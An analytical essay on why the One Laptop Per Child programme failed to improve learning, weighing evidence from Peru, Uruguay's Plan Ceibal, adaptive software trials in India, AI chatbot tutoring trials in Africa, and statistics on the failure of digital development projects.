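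Other evidence supports Toyama. Warschauer and Ames cite research in which poor children's reading and mathematics scores tended to fall after they gained access to computers. They also report that students in American laptop programs that included training and curriculum changes wrote better and often scored higher on tests. But schools that plan this carefully are probably better in other ways too, so the planning may not explain all of the improvement.

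A trial that randomly assigned schools to four groups could do much to test the amplification theory. One group would get laptops, another would get trainers who work with the teachers, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. If the theory is right, laptops should raise scores more in schools with trainers than in those without. Suppose laptops alone have no effect on scores and trainers alone raise them by 0.10 SD. If the two together raise scores by 0.20 SD, laptops add 0.10 SD, but only where there are trainers, as the theory predicts. If the two together raise scores by only 0.10 SD, the laptops add nothing and the schools could have saved the money spent on them. The evaluations of OLPC in Peru and Uruguay did not compare four such groups.

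Without that evidence, missing institutions are a more convincing explanation for why laptops broke and stayed broken, and why teachers in places like Birmingham ignored them, than for why pupils learned no more. The explanation for learning remains a reasonable guess. Uruguay shows that repair and internet access are not enough to improve learning, but it is unknown whether good teaching support would have been.

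### What Plan Ceibal was good for

De Melo and colleagues say Ceibal's key objective was digital inclusion and that better learning was a further aim. Yanguas says Uruguay wanted to close the technology gap between pupils in state and private schools. The program did well by that standard, at least for a time. Yanguas estimates that in 2011 it raised the share of young people with a computer at home from about 70 to 90 percent. The share of state primary schools with a working internet connection rose from 26 percent in 2006 to 70 percent in 2009.

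*Can one laptop per child reduce digital inequalities?* (2022) adds that Ceibal made home internet more affordable because families no longer had to buy a computer as well as a connection. Its effect on computer ownership differed between income groups. Because the older pupils had caught up by 18, Ceibal largely gave children access a few years sooner. That matters to a thirteen-year-old who would otherwise have been the only one in her class without a computer. Yanguas notes that many people regard internet access as part of freedom of expression, and would want the state to provide it whatever its effect on exam results.

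Yanguas estimates the cost at about $600 per pupil. She calculates that the same money could have paid for full-time teachers in 100 schools, an approach that has shown promising results for poor pupils in Uruguay. The teachers would have reached far fewer children, so a government that cares more about equal access than about learning might still choose the laptops.

Ceibal has also found uses for its network that OLPC did not plan. Uruguay's state primary schools had too few English teachers, so in 2012 Ceibal began providing them by video link, working with the British Council from 2013. A remote teacher gives one lesson a week, and the class's own teacher, who need not know English at the start, teaches two more from a lesson plan. The two talk each week to coordinate. The programme is consistent with Toyama's claim that technology can't substitute for missing teachers, because the children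 do have an English teacher, who uses the video link to reach classes she could not visit.

Ceibal is still running in 2026, nineteen years after it began. It moved from the XO to more ordinary laptops and dropped Sugar from its later models. As an agency with a lasting budget, Ceibal could replace a laptop model that kept breaking, whereas Birmingham's schools were left with the laptops they had.

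## Failure by redefining the goal

A project fails by redefining its goal when it misses its original aim and its leaders then declare success by a different, easier one. Uruguay's Plan Ceibal, by contrast, deserves credit for giving children more equal access to computers, because the country had made that a main aim of the program. It would deserve less credit if the government had promised higher test scores and started talking about access only when the scores disappointed.

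Redefining the goal leaves the original results no worse, but it causes harm later. Leaders who think they have succeeded have no reason to look for what went wrong, and governments that believe them may pay for the same thing again.

### Three questions about a changed goal

Changing a goal is often right. Suppose a charity promises to teach a thousand adults to read, then finds in the first month that many of them can't see the page. It tells its donors that it will spend half the money on glasses and now expects five hundred people to be reading a simple news story by the end of the year. That is an honest revision. It would not be honest for the charity to teach nobody to read and then announce that it had really wanted to start a conversation about literacy.

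Three questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Did the leaders announce the change as a change?
2. Did they make it before they knew the results?
3. Could the project miss the new goal?

Announcing a change of goal gives donors a chance to object. The timing of the change also matters, because people who already know the results can choose a goal to fit them. A late change can still be honest if they admit that they missed the old goal. The most important question is whether any result would count as missing the new goal. If none would, reaching it doesn't show whether the project worked.

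A change in OLPC's goal in 2008 could have been a response to poor sales, but not to test scores in Peru. By the end of 2007 it was clear that governments were ordering fewer laptops than expected. The first report on the test scores appeared in 2010 and a second in 2012, according to Educational Technology Debate.

OLPC's cuts to its sales targets were honest revisions. Kraemer and colleagues report that one reduced target was to make five million laptops by the end of 2008. Because that target had a number and a date, anyone could see that OLPC missed it.

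### From an education project to a count of laptops

Negroponte called OLPC an education project in 2005. He told the Carnegie Council that he wanted children to learn about learning, which he contrasted with memorising facts and being graded on them. He also hoped for effects outside school. In Edutopia's *Computers for Peace* (2007), he predicted that a child with a laptop might help her parents find buyers in other cities, and that the family's prosperity would spread to the village.

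Early in 2008, when orders were far below plan, Hardesty asked Walter Bender, OLPC's president for software, whether it had always been part of the mission not to care who made the machines (Hardesty, 2008, *Walter Bender*). "Absolutely," Bender replied, adding that the mission was not "one green-and-white laptop per child". He said "Hallelujah" when Hardesty asked how he would react if Mary Lou Jepsen, who had left OLPC to start a company, succeeded in building a $75 laptop.

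Poor sales gave Bender a reason to say that the aim was for children to have laptops of any make, but the idea was not new. In 2005, before OLPC had sold anything, Negroponte welcomed the idea of a $100 laptop from Microsoft. It was also still possible to miss this aim, which can be checked by counting the children who have laptops.

Two months later, developers were arguing over whether to put Windows on the XO. In *Negroponte on OLPC's commitment to Sugar*, Negroponte (2008) told them, "Our mission has never changed." He said the mission was to bring connected laptops for learning to children in the poorest and most remote places, and had never been to advocate "the perfect learning model". He still thought constructionism was the best educational tool, but the priority was to reach as many children as possible. He called other manufacturers' rush into cheap laptops "success of one kind"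 and said that what children did with the machines would be another kind.

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte planned to have teachers trained in constructionist methods and explicitly rejected drill-and-practice software. By 2008 he was more willing to compromise on how children learned if it meant reaching more of them. That may have been sensible, but it was a change of emphasis, and he told his developers that nothing had changed.

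Ivan Krstić, OLPC's former director of security architecture, gave a harsher account that May in an essay that Taufa (2008), in *FYI*, reposted to a mailing list. Krstić wrote that he resigned when Negroponte told him and others that the mission had never included learning and was to get as many laptops out as possible. This is one side of a private conversation, from a man who admitted he was angry, and Negroponte's email three weeks earlier does mention learning. But Krstić also reported that nobody at OLPC was officially in charge of deployment, even though half a million laptops were already in the field, and an organisation that cared mainly about what children learned would probably have filled that job.

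In September 2009 the blog UN Dispatch published an article calling OLPC a failure. Negroponte replied in *Negroponte's Response to UN Dispatch*, citing a million laptops in 19 languages and 31 countries. He said that OLPC had created the category of low-cost laptops, which now made up almost a third of world laptop production, and that he no longer heard anyone argue against the concept of one laptop per child. He admitted that the work had been harder than he expected, which he blamed on commercial interests and the press, but he did not mention what the children had learned.

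A reader discussing the dispute at LWN's *OLPC* (2009), on a Linux news site, argued that OLPC had failed by comparison with its own plans but was a runaway success next to a typical education program in a poor country. That is a reasonable defence of OLPC's record in delivering laptops, but a delivered laptop is only an expense until a child benefits from it. Negroponte also did not say how many laptops he would have considered too few.

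### The claim about truancy

Negroponte did offer evidence about schooling in OLPC News' *Nicholas Negroponte on Success of One Laptop Per Child*, an interview he gave a couple of months after Uruguay had finished supplying its primary schools with laptops. He said truancy dropped to zero everywhere OLPC went, even where 30 percent of children had been missing school.

Negroponte had not invented this goal to cover up a failure. He had said almost the same about Maine in 2005, and a school can easily check its attendance, so truancy was a fair measure of success. But his claim about it was wrong, at least in Peru, OLPC's largest customer. The first trial there found no improvement in attendance, and Cueto and colleagues note that it found no effect on enrolment either. Their own ten-year study found that pupils in schools with laptops were no more likely to finish primary school.

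He also said that as many as half of the children with laptops in Peru were teaching their parents to read and write. When he repeated the figure elsewhere, a reader of OLPC News' *What's OLPC Biggest Mistake?* asked whether any study supported it. Another pointed out that 92.9 percent of Peruvians over 15 could already read. A third replied that the laptops had gone to the least developed regions, where fewer people could. None of them knew of a study. Adult literacy would have been a good measure of OLPC's wider effects if anyone had tested the parents before and after their children received laptops.

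### The claim of 2014

In March 2014, after OLPC News had pronounced the project dead, Rodrigo Arboleda, the chief executive of the OLPC Association, answered questions in writing. The headline of Xconomy's *One Laptop Per Child CEO* (2014) quotes him as saying "We Have Achieved Our Goals". The interviewer, Wade Roush, asked how close 2.5 million laptops came to the original goal of one for each child. Arboleda said the goal was "on track to being fully realized" because no single manufacturer had a monopoly on the device, and that the idea of one computer per child had become "a fully accepted basic human right".

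Arboleda did not present this as a new goal. He said OLPC had "never wanted to be a computer project" and had gone into hardware only because established manufacturers declined to take part. He did acknowledge that OLPC would depend less on its own hardware and concentrate on promoting constructionism, internet access and programming. That was an honest revision of its future work, but he also used the new emphasis to judge its past work.

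By the time he gave his answer, sales had been far below plan for six years, and two reports from Peru had found no gain in mathematics or reading.

It would also have been very hard to fall short of the goal he described. Nobody had a monopoly on laptops in 2005, so the lack of one in 2014 is no sign of progress. A better question is whether governments accept the idea of one computer per child, which a survey of education ministries could have helped to answer. Arboleda cited no such evidence, and he listed the ministries' "status quo" mentality among the obstacles OLPC still faced, which suggests that many of them had not accepted the idea.

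He treated rival companies in a similar way. He took their cheap laptops as proof of OLPC's influence, but he also blamed "commercial greed" for holding the project back. Both claims could be true, but if rivals' success and their opposition both count in OLPC's favour, nothing they do can count against it.

Arboleda could have made a stronger claim by counting children. According to Cueto and colleagues, twenty countries in Latin America and the Caribbean gave nearly 10 million laptops to pupils in state schools between 2006 and 2012, though most were not XOs. That is about 1 percent of the billion children Negroponte had in mind, but it is a large number for one region and can be checked. It doesn't show how many of those governments were following OLPC's example, or whether their pupils had learned anything.

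OLPC's supporters kept describing it in terms that are hard to test. In 2016 the American diplomatic-studies association ADST gave OLPC an award, which Arboleda accepted. ADST's page about the award includes the statement that OLPC was "NOT a project about computers but about a change in paradigm".

### Cheaper laptops as an achievement

OLPC's influence on laptop prices is its best-supported achievement, because even its critics acknowledge it. Warschauer and Ames say OLPC is widely credited with creating pressure for low-cost machines, and they praise its advances in screens and low-power computing. Kraemer and colleagues suggest the project's "apparent failure" could be a step towards wider success. Krstić wrote that manufacturers had ignored the market for children's laptops until OLPC threatened to take their business.

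Arboleda claimed that OLPC had cut the cost of a laptop from more than $1,000 to less than $200 "in one sweep". Roush objected that other manufacturers were working on cheap laptops at the same time, helped by the steady fall in the cost of computing power. OLPC probably made cheap laptops available sooner, but none of these writers estimates how much sooner.

Lower prices benefit people who want a laptop, including many students, but most buyers were not the children OLPC had promised to help. Kraemer and colleagues say that netbook makers aimed at city consumers and schools in rich and emerging countries, whereas OLPC had designed the XO for poor rural areas.

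Krstić divided the work of a laptop program into three problems: choosing a suitable machine, getting it to the children, and using it to create lasting learning. He thought each was far harder than the one before. OLPC helped with the first by making laptops cheaper. But if laptops do not improve learning, halving their price only makes the failure less expensive. OLPC's leaders could have said they had helped lower prices but had not shown that children learned more. Instead, Arboleda called OLPC an "outstanding success", especially because it had given the organisation the chance to demonstrate on a large scale that constructionism works.

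### What mathematics and reading tests leave out

A more serious objection from constructionists is that they never set out to raise scores in mathematics and reading. Negroponte had said as much in 2005, five years before the first results from Peru, so the objection was not invented to excuse them. A child who spends a year building a game and fixing its errors may learn to break up a problem, test her guesses and keep going when they fail. A reading test would not measure most of that. Her scores might even fall if she spent time on the game that her classmates spent preparing for the test. The trials were a fair test of Peru's program, because its ministry wanted better scores, but perhaps not of Papert's idea.

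The researchers looked beyond school subjects. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Experimental Assessment of The Program One Laptop Per Child in Peru* describes a plan to examine changes in teaching and in attitudes to education, as well as learning and skills. The first trial also tested reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed. Pupils with laptops did slightly better on all three, but the differences could be due to chance.

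OLPC's supporters took these results as good news. *OLPC research*, a copy on yzu.moe of a page from OLPC's wiki, lists the outcomes of the trial. It reports that pupils with laptops were about six months ahead in cognitive skills, but lists mathematics and language without giving a result for either. When someone picks the best of several results after seeing them, that result is often due to luck. Testing the same skills again on different children would show whether this one was.

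The 2013 survey found no significant gain on the three tests combined. Reasoning had shown the clearest difference in the first trial, but in 2013 its gain was small and insignificant. Verbal fluency showed the clearest gain instead, at 0.19 SD, though this was only marginally significant. If laptops had a strong effect on one of these abilities, one would expect the same test to stand out both times. The survey therefore weakens the claim about thinking skills but is too imprecise to refute it.

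These tests are only a partial answer to the constructionists, because completing a visual pattern is not what Papert meant by learning to learn. The survey's tests of computer skills come closer to measuring that. Children who had learned how to learn about computers should have been better at using unfamiliar ones, but there was little sign that skill with the XO carried over.

A constructionist could still reply that the trials provide little evidence about constructionism, because few of these children were making anything. They rarely programmed in the first trial. In the 2013 survey, pupils in schools with laptops were 14 percentage points more likely to use an XO for entertainment, while the 10-point increase in academic use was not statistically significant. The reply is a fair defence of Papert's theory of learning, but it does not help OLPC, because Negroponte had promised that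 children with laptops would start learning this way largely by themselves, and in Peru most of them did not.

### What a fair test would have measured

A fair test of constructionism would first establish that children were making things. Researchers could collect the programs, stories and drawings on their laptops and ask judges to rate them without knowing which school they came from. To measure learning to learn, they could give each child an unfamiliar tool, a short manual and an afternoon, and record how much she worked out. Some schools would need adults who were good at helping children with projects, as Bill had in Maine, and others would get only the laptops. The researchers would choose the schools by lottery and publish in advance their measures and the result that would count as failure.

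None of the trials in Peru was designed this way. Krstić wrote in 2008 that he knew of no study showing that constructionism works on a large scale, and of no medium-sized pilot that had convincingly succeeded, including the project in Senegal that Negroponte liked to recall. By Krstić's account, the Senegal project collapsed because of mismanagement and personal conflicts and proved nothing about how children learn. He did not conclude that constructionism was wrong, and thought trying it might be the way to find out.

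OLPC published a review of the evaluations of its programs. The evidence ranged "from anecdotal to quantitative", and OLPC judged the effect on children's education to be successful overall. It favoured tailoring the evaluation to each country. This makes some sense, because a program in Rwanda may have different aims from one in Uruguay. But each country would have to choose its measures before the laptops arrived. Otherwise an evaluator who looks at attendance, motivation, computer skills and parents' opinions will almost always find something that has improved.

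A proper trial would have needed a few thousand laptops and perhaps two years. But according to OLPC News' *One Laptop Per Child and Premature Scaling*, Negroponte told a meeting of the Inter-American Development Bank, "To do a pilot project is ridiculous!"

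## Whether better technology would have worked

OLPC's critics think it offered a technical answer to a problem of schools and institutions. Someone can agree that the laptops failed to improve learning and still reject this diagnosis, because the XO may just have been the wrong technology. It came with electronic books, a word processor, games and programming tools, but no software that could detect that a child had never understood subtraction and then teach it to her. If that was the problem, the remedy is better software, and the critics' diagnosis is wrong.

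### The case for blaming the software

*LLMersion* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to learning English. A private tutor reads aloud, listens to the pupil speak and corrects her writing, but few families can afford one. Language apps are cheaper, but they mostly teach a fixed course and need an internet connection, which 2.6 billion people lack. Giving out laptops was a way to avoid both the cost and the need for a connection. The paper attributes the failure of this approach solely to the software available in 2012, when no program small enough for such a machine could read an unfamiliar text aloud, discuss it or correct a sentence.

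They argue that small language models have now removed this obstacle. A compressed model that can hold a conversation takes up about 2 gigabytes, and programs for speaking, recognising speech and translating bring the total to just over 3 gigabytes. The XO had only one gigabyte of storage, so it could not have held them. A new $200 laptop can run them offline at about reading speed, using roughly a cent of electricity an hour. The speed estimates come from hobbyists' measurements, but the argument does not depend on exact figures.

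Guo and colleagues have released a working prototype but have not tested whether anyone learns from it, and they acknowledge that running on a cheap laptop is not the same as teaching. Their explanation of OLPC's failure therefore rests on the first trial in Peru, which cannot support it. The Peruvian schools lacked teaching software, but most also lacked internet access, technical help and teachers who knew how to use the laptops, so the trial does not show that missing software was the only cause.

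Guo and colleagues also intend the prototype for someone who already reads technical English, wants to hear and speak it, and supplies the documents to study. That person will open the program without being told to, but many of the children Ames watched in Paraguay would not have done so.

### What an internet connection added

An internet connection gives an old laptop access to much better teaching material, so studies of internet access partly test the software explanation. The results of two studies from Peru appear to conflict.

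*Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, 2023) examines how second-graders' scores changed after their school went online. The 2021 draft by Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone covers 23,318 state primary schools between 2007 and 2016. A national program connected the schools at different times, so the researchers grouped them by year of connection and compared those already online with those still waiting. The gains that Cueto and colleagues cite, 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five, come from this comparison.

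Each year's tests covered a new class of second-graders, who had been at school for about two years at most, so the growing effect cannot come from the same children spending more years online. More likely, the schools got better at using the connection, though websites were improving too. The government did not choose the schools by lottery, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but Lakdawala and colleagues make a fair point that the early results alone would have led to a different conclusion.

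*Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* describes the other study, a home experiment in Lima. The researchers gave XOs to 540 children and, a year later, gave about 350 of them free high-speed internet. They also showed these children how to use educational sites, including Khan Academy, which offers free mathematics lessons and exercises. The children became better at using the internet, but not at mathematics, reading or reasoning.

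The two results are compatible. The follow-up survey took place about 17 months after the children received the laptops, when the internet connections were only four or five months old. The experiment, with a few hundred children in each group, was also too small to detect a gain of 0.03 SD, though it could have detected a large one. The Lima result is therefore evidence against the hope that a child with a laptop, an internet connection and a good free mathematics course will quickly teach herself a lot of mathematics.

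### Software that finds out what a pupil knows

The best evidence for the software explanation comes from India, where Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested a program called Mindspark in after-school centres in Delhi. Mindspark first tests each pupil to find her level, then chooses questions and explanations to match and adjusts them as she answers. It also looks for patterns in her mistakes. The firm Educational Initiatives had spent more than ten years developing the program, which had a bank of over 45,000 questions.

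Mindspark addresses a problem that its designers could describe precisely. The 2017 draft of *Disrupting Education?* found that the average sixth-grader was about two and a half years behind the curriculum in mathematics, and the average ninth-grader four and a half. Achievement among pupils in the same grade spanned five or six grade levels. Most pupils in such a class will be unable to follow a teacher who keeps to the textbook. Among pupils who did not get the program, the weakest third made no measurable progress during the study.

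The researchers recruited 619 pupils from five state schools and gave about half of them, chosen by lottery, free places at the centres. Sessions ran six days a week, and in each one pupils spent 45 minutes working alone on Mindspark and 45 minutes in a group of about fifteen with an instructor, who helped with homework and revision. After four and a half months the lottery winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.23 ahead in Hindi, although on average they had attended only 58 percent of the sessions. Strong and weak pupils gained about equally.

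The winners received the software, an instructor and about 75 extra hours of study together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Muralidharan and colleagues point to another experiment in Delhi, by Berry and Mukherjee, in which pupils of similar age received after-school group tutoring for longer, without computers, and learned no more than other pupils. This suggests that the extra hours and the instructor were not enough and that the software made the difference.

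The software might not have worked without the instructors, who encouraged pupils to keep coming and watched them use the computers. Muralidharan and colleagues think an adult may be essential for this, and suggest reading their result as a measure of how much more an instructor can achieve with the technology.

They also reviewed earlier studies and found a pattern that fits the software explanation well. Programs that supplied only computers did not improve learning, programs that let pupils review their grade's material at their own pace produced gains of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and software that adapted to each pupil produced the largest gains. One adaptive program in Indian primary schools raised mathematics scores by 0.47 SD after two years. Banerjee and colleagues published that result in 2007, the year the XO went into production.

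Guo and colleagues claim that suitable software did not yet exist. Although no program could talk about any given text, there was already one that taught mathematics. OLPC lacked such a program partly because Negroponte did not want drill-and-practice software. The software was therefore missing partly because OLPC decided what children needed before finding out, as the critics charge.

### The same software in ordinary schools

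Software that works in a special centre can fail in a classroom. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) cites an Indian trial in which replacing ordinary lessons with a computer program lowered scores, and a large program that brought Khan Academy into Brazilian mathematics classes but had no significant effect on average. In Pakistan, video lessons raised scores when the program also trained and involved the teachers, and lowered them when it did not. VoxDev's evidence review, *Using edtech in the classroom*, adds that teachers often underuse such software without oversight.

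Muralidharan and Singh then worked with the government of Rajasthan to fit Mindspark into the school day. They took 80 state schools, paired them by size and chose one from each pair at random. Each chosen school got a computer lab, with batteries to cover power cuts, and sent every class there for six of its 48 weekly lessons. Where there were too few computers, two pupils shared one. A locally hired assistant, paid about $150 a month, kept the machines running and helped pupils log in. The assistants had no training in teaching and were not expected to teach.

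After 18 months, pupils in these schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.20 ahead in Hindi. Some schools took time from other subjects to make up for lost lessons, but the extra hours do not explain the gain, because the effect was nearly the same in classes where total time for the subject had not changed. The pupils made these gains while sharing computers, which is evidence against Papert's view that sharing a computer defeats its purpose.

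The pupils did no better in their school examinations. Those examinations test the official curriculum, while over 97 percent of the mathematics questions that Mindspark gave to eighth-graders came from lower grades. A pupil can learn a lot by advancing from third-grade to fifth-grade mathematics and still fail an eighth-grade paper. Muralidharan and Singh's tests covered the whole range of grade levels, so they could detect such progress, though it may matter less to a parent who cares about the certificate.

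In the third year, to save money, the program assigned each assistant to three or four schools, and pupils' use of Mindspark fell by about half. The program's managers saw this in the software's records and worked with the schools, and by November use was back to its earlier level. The link between time on Mindspark and learning stayed about as strong as before, so the software apparently taught just as well per hour, but how much pupils used it depended on the staff supporting the schools.

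The support was much lighter than many of OLPC's critics would have expected. Observers found teachers in the lab only about half the time, and the assistants needed no special skills. But the sessions were in the timetable, someone was in the room, and falls in use were noticed. Peru's program had no fixed laptop lessons and no comparable way to notice when use fell.

The program cost about $78 per pupil over two years, or $35 for each 0.1 SD gain in mathematics. The comparable figure for Peru's XOs was at least $400, but that included the full price of the laptop, whereas Muralidharan and Singh spread the cost of hardware over five years. Spreading the XO's price over five years too lowers its figure to $160, still more than four times as much. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in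 India* that by 2024–25 Mindspark was in more than 2,200 government schools with over 266,000 pupils.

### Trials of AI tutors

Mindspark chooses from questions people wrote in advance. A chatbot can explain anything a pupil asks about, so it is closer to the tutor that Guo and colleagues describe. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank test of a chatbot in nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria.

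First-year pupils, typically aged 15, could volunteer for twelve after-school English sessions of 90 minutes each, spread over six weeks in June and July 2024. A lottery decided who got a place. The winners worked in pairs in a computer lab with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher with three days' training started each session by using a prepared prompt to instruct the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. The teacher then walked around to keep the pairs on task. Monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and internet failures. The volunteers who lost the lottery had only their usual lessons.

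The winners scored 0.24 SD higher in English on the final test and 0.31 SD higher on the whole test, which also included questions about AI and computers. They scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own English examination, which covered much more than the sessions had. The school examination result matters most because the researchers did not write that examination and it was not about chatbots.

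The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 64 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test, which could bias the comparison if the missing pupils differed between the groups. De Simone and colleagues estimated how large this bias could be and still found a gain. One school supplied a third of the pupils in the program, and without it the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. But some teachers let losers into the sessions, which would have made the gain look smaller than it was.

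De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, which partly reflects how little pupils there learn in an ordinary year. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year, assuming every session adds as much as the last. The results from Rajasthan make that assumption doubtful. Pupils were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics after 18 months and only 0.24 SD ahead after about 30, because they forgot some of what they had gained.

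The chatbot's effect again cannot be separated from that of 18 extra hours of English and a teacher in the room. In *People-centred AI in education*, Barron, who helped to run the trial, credits a design that put teachers and students at the centre. She may be right, but there was no comparison group that used the chatbot without a teacher. Pupils who were already doing well and those from better-off homes gained more, as Toyama's theory of amplification predicts. That pattern did not appear with Mindspark in Delhi or Rajasthan.

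De Simone and colleagues describe two other trials relevant to supervision. In Ghana, pupils who could use a phone for an hour a week to study independently with an AI mathematics tutor gained 0.36 SD. This is the best result so far for the view that capable software needs little support, though the pupils still had a set time and were given a phone to use. In Türkiye, pupils did better at mathematics while they had a chatbot, but it could harm their learning when they relied on it too heavily. A version with instructions to protect learning did better. VoxDev's review also warns that AI could make pupils look more engaged while they learn less.

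Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so newer trials may well find larger effects from the same number of sessions. But a better model will do little for pupils who never use it or who ask it to write their homework.

People who build AI services in poorer countries also report that the software is only part of the work. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers and subject experts from eight projects, including a reading tool for children and a lesson planner for teachers. It concludes that human resources mattered more than technical expertise alone, for example in adapting the systems to local languages and checking their answers. The study did not measure whether users benefited. The interviewees may also have overrated the importance of their own work, though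 the developers among them had little reason to play down the technology.

### El Salvador's national program

In December 2025, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI to bring its chatbot Grok to state schools. xAI (2025) described a two-year program for more than 5,000 schools and over a million pupils, with tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each child. Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan* adds that teachers will get tools for planning lessons and grading. In April 2026, Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* still said only that the program was expected to reach that many schools and pupils.

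This plan is better than OLPC's in some ways. It includes teachers as partners, it is tied to the curriculum, and a chatbot can teach. But xAI's announcement contains no target for what pupils should learn, no comparison schools and no outside evaluator. Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation", and xAI promised new methods and data to guide the use of AI in classrooms elsewhere. Without a comparison group, records of how often pupils used Grok won't show whether they learned more because of it.

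Mindspark expanded more slowly, from a trial with 619 pupils to one with 80 schools and only then to thousands. El Salvador could also have learned from a 2022 study conducted there by Büchel and others, cited by De Simone and colleagues, in which adaptive software worked well in mixed classes with poorly qualified teachers. No country can equip 5,000 schools on the same day, so some children must wait even if a government in a hurry skips the trials. Drawing lots for the order in which schools are equipped would create a comparison group at almost no cost.

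### The trial that would settle it

According to both the software explanation and the critics' explanation, OLPC's laptops lacked teaching software and its schools lacked support. The two explanations differ on what would happen if a program supplied only the software or only the support. The table sorts the trials by what pupils had.

| | Little or no supervision | An adult running regular sessions |
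|---|---|---|
| **No teaching software** | XOs in Peru: no gain | Group tutoring in Delhi: no gain |
| **Teaching software or lessons** | Online lessons at home in Lima: no gain; videos in Pakistan without teacher training: a loss | Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan, Copilot in Benin City: gains of about 0.2 to 0.4 SD |

The clear successes had both better software and somebody making sure that children used it, which supports the middle position that both were necessary. The two explanations differ on whether unsupervised teaching software would work, and there is little evidence on this. Neither the videos nor the websites of 2012 could respond to a child as a good AI tutor can, and the Ghanaian result suggests that responsive software might do well with very little supervision. The trials also took place in different countries with pupils of different ages, so supervision may not explain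 why some succeeded and others failed.

The four-group trial that would test Toyama's theory could settle this too, if every school got the same computers and the groups differed in software and supervision. Group A would get ordinary programs such as a word processor and a browser, and group B the same programs with fixed weekly sessions and an assistant to run them. Group C would get a good AI tutor and no further help, and group D the tutor, the sessions and the assistant. If each letter stands for the group's average score, the answer is the tutor's effect with support minus its effect without:

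(D − B) − (C − A)

If the tutor raises scores equally with or without support, Guo and colleagues are right that the software was the only obstacle. If it raises them only with support, better software alone would not have made OLPC succeed.

The trial would need many schools, because its answer combines the errors of four averages. If scores vary between schools as much as they did in Peru's first trial, then by a rough calculation about 700 schools would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD. The lottery should assign whole schools, not individual pupils, because in Benin City pupils who lost the lottery got into the sessions anyway. The trial should last at least three years, because internet connections in Peru took at least that long to show much benefit. Pupils should take the tests without the chatbot, and the tests should cover material from earlier grades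 as well as their own. If group C did poorly, the tutor's records would show whether it taught badly or nobody used it.

Seven hundred schools is a large trial for researchers, but it is about a seventh of the number in El Salvador's program.

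## Whether other digital development projects failed in the same way

Critics of solutionism usually present OLPC as typical of digital projects in poor countries and cite other well-known failures as evidence. Because the critics picked those cases after the projects had failed, the cases can't show how often projects that start with a device fail.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 projects fail, and that half of all projects ignore local conditions but are no more likely to fail than the rest. A critic who studies only the failures will find 40 that ignored local conditions and may blame the failures on that. The critic would have to look at the 20 successes to see that 10 of them ignored local conditions too. To test the critics' claim, we need to know how often digital projects fail and what the successful ones did differently.

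### How often digital projects fail

The most quoted figures come from Richard Heeks, who developed the idea of the design-reality gap. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes his 2003 estimate for e-government, the public sector's use of computers and networks. He estimated that 35 percent of projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 percent were partial failures and 15 percent were successes. In a total failure, the government either never puts the system into use or abandons it immediately. A partial failure misses its major goals or has significant undesirable results.

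These are informed estimates that don't come from a random sample of projects. Partial failure is also a very broad category. In the Communication Initiative's summary of an earlier article by Heeks, the category includes projects that could not be sustained. OLPC would be a partial failure by this standard, but so would many ambitious projects that did some good.

Newer research has not produced much better numbers. A similar split, with about 30 percent total failures and 50 to 60 percent partial ones, has circulated since, but it counts projects that went over budget or missed a deadline as partial failures. *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries* (Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka, 2021) reviewed the literature and found mostly qualitative studies, which can explain how a project went wrong but not how many others did. The United Nations regularly surveys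 e-government, but as a column for the internet-rights network APC points out, the surveys mostly measure what governments supply, such as websites, and provide little information on who uses them.

*Capturing Technology for Development*, a 2011 review by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, has the most detailed figures. It covers the bank's work on information and communication technology between 2003 and 2010. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of project. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) in the table is the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies.

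| Kind of project | Share that achieved its aims |
|---|---|
| IFC investments in telecommunications companies | About 75% |
| Loans for reforming telecommunications policy | 60% |
| Computer systems in projects on government and public services | Nearly 60%, including those still expected to succeed |
| Projects to extend access to poor or underserved people | 30% |
| IFC investments in local information technology companies | About 25% |

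OLPC most resembles the projects for poor or underserved people, which did badly. Of 24 investment projects meant to extend coverage to underserved areas, 11 had been cancelled or missed their aims, and only two had fully succeeded. Four were still at an early stage.

People soon made this failure out to be much larger than it was. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012) describes a conference speaker who wrongly said that the evaluators had labelled 80 percent of the bank's $4.2 billion a failure. The bank's own lending for the sector was $875 million, about a fifth of the total, and the access projects were only part of that.

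In a World Bank blog post, David McKenzie, an economist at the bank, pointed out a more basic weakness in the evaluators' method. They judged projects by whether they met their stated targets and hardly ever asked what would have happened without the projects. For example, they credited reforms that the bank supported in Armenia with raising mobile phone subscriptions from 10 to 85 percent of the population between 2005 and 2009, when mobile phones were spreading rapidly almost everywhere. This method can also count a project as a failure when it did a lot of good but missed an unrealistic target.

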